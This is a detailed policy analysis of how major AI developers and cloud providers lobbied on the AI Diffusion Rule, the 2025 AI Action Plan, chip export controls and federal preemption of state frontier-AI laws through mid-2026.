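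Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards for trusted data centres, the part that Oracle found most burdensome. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the standards and asked for more money for the Commerce Department to implement the rule. He objected to the numerical caps and to the treatment of countries such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, where Microsoft had large operations. He wrote that customers there could no longer be confident of getting the computing power they would need, and might turn to China.

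Smith had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion. The rule probably would not have stopped it. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. If its computing power were distributed in proportion to its spending, 7% of that year's budget would be $5.6 billion, eight times the Polish investment. This assumes that Microsoft would have obtained trusted status, which seems likely. The more serious problem was probably the one Smith emphasised, that customers choosing a supplier for the next decade would not want to depend on a quota that Washington could change.

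*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) includes "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in its subtitle. The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, as it did for Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres. But Microsoft had lobbied against the rule before it came out, alongside Nvidia and Oracle, according to a New York Times report that Fortune cited. It is more plausible that Microsoft made the best of a rule it disliked than that it wanted the rule.

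In its March submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Google accepted the rule's national security goals but said the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*). Using its own TPUs would not have helped Google much, because the limits on foreign computing power covered any sufficiently powerful chip, whoever designed it.

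Amazon does not appear to have published a position on the rule. It was about as exposed to the rule as Microsoft and Google, but that does not show what it wanted. Meta had not published its March submission either. The rule affected Meta less directly because Meta did not rent out cloud computing and BIS had exempted open-weight models like Llama.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the rule, although both rented their chips. They had no chip sales to lose from an export cap, which could leave more chips for American customers.

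OpenAI wanted to relax the AI Diffusion Rule. Christopher Lehane (2025) sent the company's proposals to the White House on 13 March. Fortune (2025) reported that the proposals would have admitted more countries to the top tier, where chip purchases were unlimited, if those countries committed to "democratic AI principles". OpenAI did not ask the government to scrap the rule, and it wanted export controls to protect America's lead in AI.

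OpenAI is unusually frank about the commercial side in its summary, where it recommends looking at foreign countries through a "commercial growth lens" and estimating the size of the market in each. Its proposal would have kept chips away from Chinese competitors and let friendly countries buy enough chips to become large customers, and OpenAI could gain from both. OpenAI may still be sincere about the democratic principles, but a company with no interest in them could have made the same proposal.

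Anthropic was the only one of these companies to support the rule wholeheartedly. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, says the company "strongly supports" the rule and asks the administration to preserve and strengthen it. Anthropic expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027, so it thought a delay of even a few months could matter. It argued that the government should keep the rule in force while making any changes, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

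Anthropic asked the government to let middle-tier countries with good security get more chips by signing agreements with the United States. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign such an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. That agreement would cover remote access by China and local companies' work with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more enforcement funding for BIS and a reduction in the 1,700-chip exemption, which it valued at about $40 million per order.

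Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) explains the last request by saying that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit. This summary describes the loophole badly, because BIS added up each buyer's exempt purchases over a calendar year, so one buyer could not legally have done this. But Anthropic's worry was reasonable, because a smuggler with several shell companies could have. Thirty shell companies, each buying 1,700 chips, would have had 51,000 in total, more than a national cap, without applying for a licence. Together, the companies would have needed about $1.2 billion, as well as false certificates.

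Anthropic's evidence of smuggling was mixed. In one directly relevant case, Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. Another example was a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea for $12 million, or about $226 per chip. That is roughly a hundredth of the price Anthropic gave for an H100, so they cannot have been comparable AI chips. The processors that a traveller hid in a prosthetic baby bump were ordinary Intel ones for PCs, as the title of Anthropic's source shows. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

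Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of leading American models was growing fivefold each year, compared with threefold for Chinese models. Chinese growth had slowed since late 2021, which Anthropic took as a sign that export controls were working. But the United States did not restrict AI chip exports until October 2022, so the controls cannot explain why the slowdown began, though they may well explain why it continued.

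Anthropic's deeper disagreement with Oracle was over what countries would do if they could not buy American chips. Glueck thought they would buy Chinese ones and run models like DeepSeek's on them. Anthropic pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had named the chip embargo as his company's main constraint. It added that only about 20% of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were free of defects and that DeepSeek reportedly thought Chinese hardware and software were years from being a real alternative. If China could not make enough good chips for itself, it would have few to sell to countries such as Brazil or Poland.

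That is a good answer for 2025 and perhaps 2026, but a weaker one over the longer period in which countries choose their suppliers. Glueck and Smith worried about that longer period, while Anthropic thought the next two or three years would be decisive.

Anthropic's comment praised the rule's "domestic compute requirements", which concern where companies build data centres. Anthropic feared that foreign subsidies would draw AI infrastructure overseas, as had happened with solar panels and batteries, and it liked the requirement that American operators keep half of their computing power in the United States. The requirement did not oblige developers to test models or report training runs, although the phrase may sound like support for compute-based safety duties.

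Anthropic's position suited its business, since it stood to gain if more chips stayed in the United States. In its comment, it wrote that a chip shortage was holding back American labs and that there were not enough chips and grid components to build both at home and abroad. But Anthropic also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have bound Anthropic too because its models were closed. The exception for American-owned data centres would have softened the effect, but Nvidia and Oracle asked for no comparable restrictions on themselves.

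Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Ben Buchanan, a former Biden official and one of the main architects of the AI Diffusion Rule, was advising Anthropic by May 2025. White House officials had complained at a meeting that the company had hired several people from the Biden administration. Anthropic declined to comment.

Buchanan's link to Anthropic is a fair reason to ask who was influencing whom. It would be more damaging if he had worked for Anthropic while designing the rule, but Albergotti did not report that he had. An official who supports chip controls might naturally go on to advise a company that also supports them. Still, Anthropic publicly defended a policy that one of its advisers had helped write, and its comment to BIS did not mention him.

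### The withdrawal

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due to begin on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. The public docket had received 67 comments, and BIS retitled the rulemaking "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

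The decision was welcome news for Nvidia, which had said in January that it looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's approach, and for Oracle, which had asked for this decision. Governments in the middle tier also had reason to be pleased. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, noted that the rule had caused a backlash among allies and partners. The result was more mixed for Microsoft, because the decision removed the caps but also the security standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. OpenAI had wanted more countries to be allowed to buy chips without limits, and now no country faced a cap under the rule.

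Anthropic had warned two weeks earlier that any pause would help China stockpile chips. The administration instead agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, hoping to draw both countries closer and keep Chinese suppliers out. Albergotti reported that Buchanan opposed the deal. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more measured in public. He saw value in an AI economy built on American chips around the world, but compared the new data centres to factories that could make both cars and tanks, and said those in countries with weaker ties to the United States would need especially careful security.

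## The March 2025 AI Action Plan submissions

In early 2025, while the AI Diffusion Rule was still in place, the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all answered this request, which had a deadline of 15 March, so their answers are easier to compare than letters about different bills in different years.

The request favored lighter regulation. NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, said the plan should sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. A company that wanted more rules had to argue against that premise. Vice President J.D. Vance had also told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

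The companies adjusted their language on safety accordingly. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column whose author disclosed having a partner at Anthropic, counted just one use of the word "safety" in OpenAI's and Google's filings and none in Meta's. OpenAI actually used it at least three times, but one was in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and the other two were about promoting American interests and "pro-growth" policies abroad. Anthropic still wrote about dangerous models, but presented them as a national security problem.

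### What the six companies asked for

Anthropic (2025) filed its submission on 6 March. OpenAI and Google both filed a week later, Google under the title *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, this section relies on passages quoted in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), and on summaries in PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. These two sources may omit some of the requests in the companies' filings.

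| Company | Chip exports to China | State AI laws | Federal testing or reporting | Compute and energy at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keep strict controls and perhaps extend them to more chips | Preempt frontier-model rules for companies in a federal partnership | Voluntary | Faster permits, public finance, priority orders for power equipment |
| Anthropic | Add the H20 chip, fund enforcement, stop smuggling | No request | Build government testing, and require tests if evidence of serious risk emerges | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
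| Google | Better enforcement, but no specific request on China | Preempt laws on frontier models | Technical standards, developed with industry | Faster permits, more transmission lines |
| Meta | None reported on chips; opposed controls on open models | Preempt | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported | Fund NIST, the federal standards agency; voluntary risk management | A modern grid, data-centre permits, American-made equipment |
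| Amazon | None reported | None reported | Risk-based practices, developed with agencies | Nuclear power, transmission lines, faster permits |

The developers agreed most easily on electricity. Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take a cluster drawing about five gigawatts. It proposed a target of 50 gigawatts for the United States, more than the increase of nearly 40 gigawatts that Google cited for AI data centres worldwide between 2024 and 2026.

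Given these numbers, training runs could soon routinely exceed a fixed compute threshold. Five gigawatts would run four million H100s at about 1.25 kilowatts each. If each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, as Meta's did when training Llama 3.1, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about 17 hours. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed a training-run threshold in its filing.

### OpenAI's offer to Washington

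OpenAI's filing, which Lehane sent to the White House, put preemption of state rules first, ahead of export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. It proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about new capabilities and risks. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models.

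The only state rule that OpenAI named was SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Because that bill had a compute threshold, OpenAI was objecting to a compute rule and not just to AI regulation in general. It did not propose a federal duty to replace the state ones.

OpenAI's proposed bargain required little of the companies. OpenAI called it "purely voluntary and optional" and did not say what a company would have to do to keep its protection. The government could test models, but OpenAI named no test that a model had to pass and no consequence for failing one. By contrast, Altman had asked in 2023 for an agency that could revoke licences.

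There is a decent case for a voluntary scheme. Protection from state law would be valuable enough to attract most developers, and the government might learn more from willing partners than from a mandatory rule that fails to pass Congress. But the case depends on the government being able to withdraw the protection from a company that stops cooperating, and OpenAI did not suggest how it could.

OpenAI also left unclear how much state law it wanted to displace. It complained about 781 AI-related state bills and asked for relief from them, but the protection it described covered only rules on frontier model security, presumably a small fraction of the 781.

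OpenAI was much stricter about China. It wanted to keep the existing chip controls on China and on every other country under an American arms embargo. It suggested extending the controls to chips for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning, and to the components used to make AI chips and data centres. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so chips that run models well are also useful for improving them. OpenAI also wanted Washington to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips.

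### The argument from Chinese competition

OpenAI linked these two positions with an argument about relative speed. Its premise was that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI cited as evidence DeepSeek's R1, which it rated as at best equal to several American models.

It then listed four Chinese advantages. First, an authoritarian state can quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. Second, China can use its Belt and Road investment programme to push its AI on countries that need infrastructure. Third, China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage". American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws mostly slow down the Americans. Fourth, and similarly, OpenAI expected Chinese developers to train on copyrighted material regardless of the law.

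If what matters is the gap between the United States and China, it makes sense to slow China down by restricting its access to chips and to speed up American developers by relaxing their rules. OpenAI could therefore favour heavy government intervention in the chip trade and very little in its own training runs without contradicting itself. It was also right about enforcement, since California can sue a company in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou.

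OpenAI's argument depends on how much state laws would slow developers down, which it did not estimate. Chip controls can plausibly delay a rival by years. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 27 months of progress at that rate to match the model the leader trains today. State laws would have to delay American models by a large part of that time to have a comparable effect.

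Paperwork would not slow AI developers much. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs across the whole industry. Even ten times as much would be only 25 jobs. Testing requirements and the threat of lawsuits could cause longer delays, and a company might reasonably worry more about those.

This argument about China and OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws also support different remedies. The patchwork is a good reason to want a single federal law, and a mandatory national standard would have been enough to solve it. The argument about China supports OpenAI's voluntary partnership instead, because a binding federal law would still impose costs on American companies that Chinese companies escape.

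OpenAI also used Chinese competition to support most of its other requests. It wrote that without the right to train on copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also warned that if America didn't move fast on infrastructure, investors' money would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before the company was widely known. The argument could still be sound, even though it can't be their original reason for wanting those policies.

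OpenAI supported government intervention at home when it helped to build data centres. It asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres' orders for gas turbines and transformers priority over other customers'. Biden had used the same law to make companies report large training runs.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls than OpenAI did, and it didn't mention state AI laws. Its most specific request was to control the H20, a less powerful chip that, as Fortune noted, Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to get around the existing limits. Anthropic accepted that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, but argued that it was excellent at generating text and therefore valuable for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's suggestion about inference chips was similar but didn't name the H20.

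On domestic policy, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests for powerful models, and give the government the classified computing systems needed to run them. It also wrote that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical national security risks. The government would first need to be able to gather and weigh that evidence.

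This was cautious, given what Anthropic already knew. It told the White House that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown concerning improvements in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It had also found that R1 answered most questions about such weapons even when the user's malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic could have used these findings to argue for immediate mandatory testing, but it may have thought the evidence was still too thin or that this administration would not listen.

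Anthropic connected export controls to domestic duties better than OpenAI did. A foreign government that stole a frontier model would have the benefit of chips it could not buy, so chip controls are much less useful if American labs are easy to steal from. Anthropic therefore wanted NIST to write new security standards for the clusters that train and run models. But it proposed using government purchasing to encourage companies to adopt better security, so a company with no federal contracts could ignore the standards.

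Like the others, Anthropic had a commercial interest in its proposals. It wanted the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one.

Google agreed with OpenAI about state laws but did not share its enthusiasm for chip controls. It called the regulation of frontier models "properly a federal prerogative" and asked for a national framework focused on security, which could in principle include binding duties. However, Google wrote that technical standards are often better than "terms or thresholds in law or policy" because they keep up with the technology. This is a mild objection to rules like the 10^26 threshold. According to Platformer, Google did not want developers to be responsible when customers misuse their models.

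On exports, Google mainly criticised the Biden administration's rules, including the AI Diffusion Rule. It wanted "balanced" controls and faster licensing, but it also supported stronger enforcement, asking for more resources for BIS and better tools to catch smugglers.

Meta also opposed export controls, in its case on open-weight models like its own Llama. It argued that such controls would take the United States out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard that the rest of the world builds on. OpenAI had made much the same argument about state laws, which it said would bind only American companies. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the researchers who had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Carvão and colleagues report that Meta also wanted federal preemption, to avoid an "unworkable regulatory environment" of conflicting state laws.

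### How many companies fit the asymmetry

Of the six companies, only OpenAI clearly supported denying chips to China while opposing duties at home. Anthropic supported denying chips to China but did not oppose duties at home. Google and Meta opposed state duties but did not ask for tighter chip controls on China. Microsoft and Amazon took neither position in the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote.

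The count for Microsoft and Amazon could easily be wrong. Carvão and colleagues' summary lists both companies as supporters of export controls and groups Amazon with OpenAI and Meta as favouring preemption, but it doesn't quote either company asking for these policies. If the summary is right, Amazon shows the full asymmetry and Microsoft half of it. Google would also show the full asymmetry if its support for better enforcement counts as support for keeping chips from China. The highest defensible count is therefore three companies with the full asymmetry and three with half.

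There are reasons to trust Carvão and colleagues' summary less than their quotations, which also need some care. They say Anthropic warned that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" the regime. They also present Anthropic as an advocate of mandatory testing without stressing the condition it attached. They conclude that Amazon sees open models as a security risk, but the line they quote is about using AI for cyber defence.

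### The other 10,000 comments

The government published 10,068 comments in April, after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. At least two groups used language models to analyse all of them.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), found that about 93% of submissions came from individuals. Most of these were very short and negative, and about 95% concerned copyright. IFP therefore focused on 721 submissions from organisations, extracting 4,784 recommendations and sorting them into 20 topics.

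Only 194 recommendations, or 4%, were about export controls, compared with 1,129 about infrastructure. More than half of the 194 were proposals to strengthen the controls or make them work better, for example by giving BIS more money or setting new limits on chips like the H20. Many others were proposals to simplify licensing and reduce harm to American companies. Support for tighter controls was therefore common among the organisations that raised the subject, and not limited to companies that compete with Chinese developers. According to IFP, frontier developers tended to stress deregulation, infrastructure and engagement abroad, and to avoid discussing evidence of AI's risks. IFP counted recommendations, so an organisation that made many affected the totals more than one that made a single strong demand.

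Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the whole set. They discarded 485 comments as too vague, off-topic or unserious, which left 9,583: 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. Nvidia was not among the 16. The model gave most comments two labels from six worldviews, including "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

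The researchers checked Gemini's labels against those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The labels matched about 99% of the time for type of organisation and about 85% for worldview. Two models can make the same mistake, so this shows consistency more than accuracy.

The classification has a bigger problem with chip controls, because Gemini's instructions were to label a comment "national security hawk" if it stressed American leadership in a global race, with export controls listed as one sign of this. A company that opposed export controls because it thought they would help China win could get the same label as one that wanted them tightened. The classification is more useful for showing the broad divide that Carvão and colleagues found between industry, which stressed competitiveness and preemption, and civil society groups, which stressed accountability and rights.

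### What the July plan adopted

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, gave most of the companies something they had asked for. It promised stronger enforcement of chip controls and fewer loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment, which suited both OpenAI and Anthropic. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also describes plans to keep working with frontier developers to understand national security risks and to sell packages of American AI to allies. The sales plan is close to OpenAI's idea of treating friendly countries as a market. CNAS saw a broader shift from restricting American technology abroad to promoting it. Amazon welcomed the plan and stressed energy and infrastructure. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's March filing, but that the country still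 needed strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development. The plan was not binding, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explains, but President Trump issued executive orders alongside it to speed up data-centre permits and promote AI exports. He could not grant the preemption that OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted by executive order, because that would take an act of Congress, as OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote.

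## Requests for federal preemption of state AI laws

When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, American developers no longer had any domestic federal duties based on the size of a training run. Three states later imposed such duties: California with SB 53 in September 2025, New York with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Congress has not enacted one, so a federal law that overrode the three statutes without replacing them would leave the country with no binding training-run threshold. A stricter federal replacement would give the largest developers more duties than they have now.

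### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption in a budget bill. On 11 May 2025, the Energy and Commerce Committee released text that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The same section directed federal agencies to adopt commercial AI (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, late changes exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties and limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists other exceptions, for generally applicable laws and for measures that promote innovation. A civil law like SB 1047 would not have qualified for any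 of these exceptions, so no state could have enforced that kind of training-run threshold until 2035.

The Senate planned to pass the budget through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but restricts a bill to federal spending and revenue. A ban on state AI laws does not obviously meet that restriction, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied it to federal funding. His text of 5 June would have withheld broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI.

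The Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns about the link between the moratorium and broadband funding, and Cruz rewrote it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues that the new version still threatened far more than the $500 million the bill added to the broadband programme, and probably all $42.5 billion. A rural state could then have lost its internet grants over a law on deepfakes. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican senators objected to that risk and to losing AI laws their own states valued.

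One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains that the deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. Blackburn then abandoned it and joined Democrats in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

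Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete his own provision once it was clearly going to fail, and others may have done the same. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat on poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and thinks many of the 99 would accept a different ban on state AI laws.

### Which companies supported the moratorium

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025) names Altman among the executives who favoured it. Amazon and Google were less visible, but their lobbyists pressed for it, as did trade groups such as CCIA.

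| Company | Request to the White House, March 2025 | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | Altman supported it |
| Google | Preemption with a national framework | Supported it through lobbyists and trade groups |
| Meta | Preemption | Made it a top priority |
| Microsoft | None reported | Made it a top priority |
| Amazon | None reported | Supported it through lobbyists and trade groups |
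| Anthropic | None | Opposed it |

The moratorium went further than the proposals OpenAI and Google had filed in March. OpenAI had offered to tell the government about new capabilities and risks in return for protection from state rules. The moratorium would have given it that protection without the disclosures. Google had asked for a national framework, which the moratorium did not contain. Both companies could support the moratorium without abandoning their earlier proposals, since Congress could have added federal rules later, but they would have had much less reason to press for those rules once the state laws were gone.

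Albergotti reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had annoyed White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. In a New York Times article on 5 June, Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology that might change the world within two years. He argued that states would be unable to act and would have no national policy to fall back on.

Amodei's alternative was a federal transparency standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for national security and other serious risks, and what they do about the results. He accepted that such a standard could supersede state laws, so Anthropic objected only to preemption without a federal standard. The offer required little of Anthropic, which already published such a policy. But the other large developers could have made the same offer just as easily, and several already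 had similar policies.

### The defence bill and the December 2025 order

Trump revived the idea of preemption in November 2025 with a post demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the NDAA. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, major AI developers supported a federal standard, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led a late push to include preemption in the bill.

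The proposal before Congress would have overridden most state AI laws without adding a federal framework, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). A developer that called for a national standard could therefore have ended up with no standard at all if the provision had passed. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the NDAA was the wrong place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded from the two defeats that it was politically impossible to have little or no AI regulation. Two rushed attempts to attach a ban to unrelated bills may not support so strong a conclusion, but sponsors did offer more federal regulation in 2026.

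Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Besides the Justice Department task force, it had three main parts:

- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would become ineligible for part of the broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its consumer protection statute overrides state AI laws.
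- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) notes that the standard, if adopted, would override conflicting state requirements.

Only the third part might have replaced laws like SB 53 with a federal duty, and the commission was free to decide against it. The order named just one state law, Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination by automated systems and had no compute threshold. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act as other possible targets.

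A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute, unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or is unlawful for some other reason. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* stresses that companies' obligations stay the same until a court rules that way. The interstate commerce argument looks hard to win against SB 53, which treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco.

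Lawsuits may still have helped weaken Colorado's AI law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives this sequence but does not establish that the lawsuits caused the change. Colorado politicians had been arguing about the original law since they passed it. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

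### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked for a law by the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that technology companies praised the framework for overriding state laws on developers' liability and for avoiding a new federal rulemaking agency. The framework nominally tied preemption to a national standard, but gave frontier developers few requirements to meet.

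The Great American AI Act offered a more even trade. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California), who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a bill. For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

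In return, the draft would have turned the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal ones. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire licensed auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, adds that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, and that CAISI, which would run the system, could receive $100 million a year, up from $15 million.

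Most of the argument was over the words "specifically regulating". Trahan's office expected the clause to preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, but not any law about how companies deploy or use AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubted that courts would read it so narrowly. Some state laws formally regulate chatbots that are already on sale, but a company can obey them only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expected courts to look at that practical effect. He cited a Supreme Court case in which the Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

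Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He worried less about preempting existing state laws than about blocking those that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models would be more dangerous and legislators perhaps more willing to act. The concern is reasonable, but it depends on states legislating well in those years and Congress failing to do so.

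The sponsors narrowed the clause. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after seven weeks of comments. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years (later five) | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Those that courts strike down | Possibly a disclosure standard |
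| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Federal transparency, incident reporting and audits above 10^26 operations |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus emergency federal orders to stop a model |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law gives a regulator as much power over a training run. Preemption under the act would leave the largest developers with stricter compute-based duties than they have today.

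Two details could still weaken those duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write some of the essential rules. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. As the summary describes it, the department could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As better algorithms let developers match today's largest models with less compute, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself, because states could not set a lower one for the same duties.

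Frontier developers did not quickly endorse either text. *What They're Saying*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, collects praise for the FRONTIER Act from think tanks and advocacy groups but quotes no AI developer. Industry, labour and civil society groups had opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

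The developers did change their own proposals, OpenAI most of all. In March 2025 it proposed preemption with a voluntary partnership. That summer it supported the moratorium, and in 2026 it proposed mandatory federal rules that would override state ones. Anthropic had accepted preemption in exchange for a binding federal standard since June 2025, and in 2026 it proposed a stricter standard. There is weaker evidence of a similar change at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, because any of them could endorse a "federal standard" in late 2025 without accepting binding federal rules. The provision on offer did not include such a standard.

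### Would fifty sets of rules slow American companies?

Supporters of preemption argue that complying with fifty different laws would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on. As evidence, they have usually cited the number of bills. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* gave a count of about 1,000, which included local measures and laws already in force. KQED reported that the Transparency Coalition, which supports state legislation, counted nearly 600 draft bills in 2025. OpenAI had cited a figure of 781 in March.

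Most state AI bills never become law. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to MultiState figures cited by S&P Global, and most of those have nothing to do with training frontier models. By mid-2026, only three states had passed frontier safety laws, all with the same threshold and much the same transparency duties. Companies can manage the differences. For instance, California generally allows 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours will usually satisfy all three.

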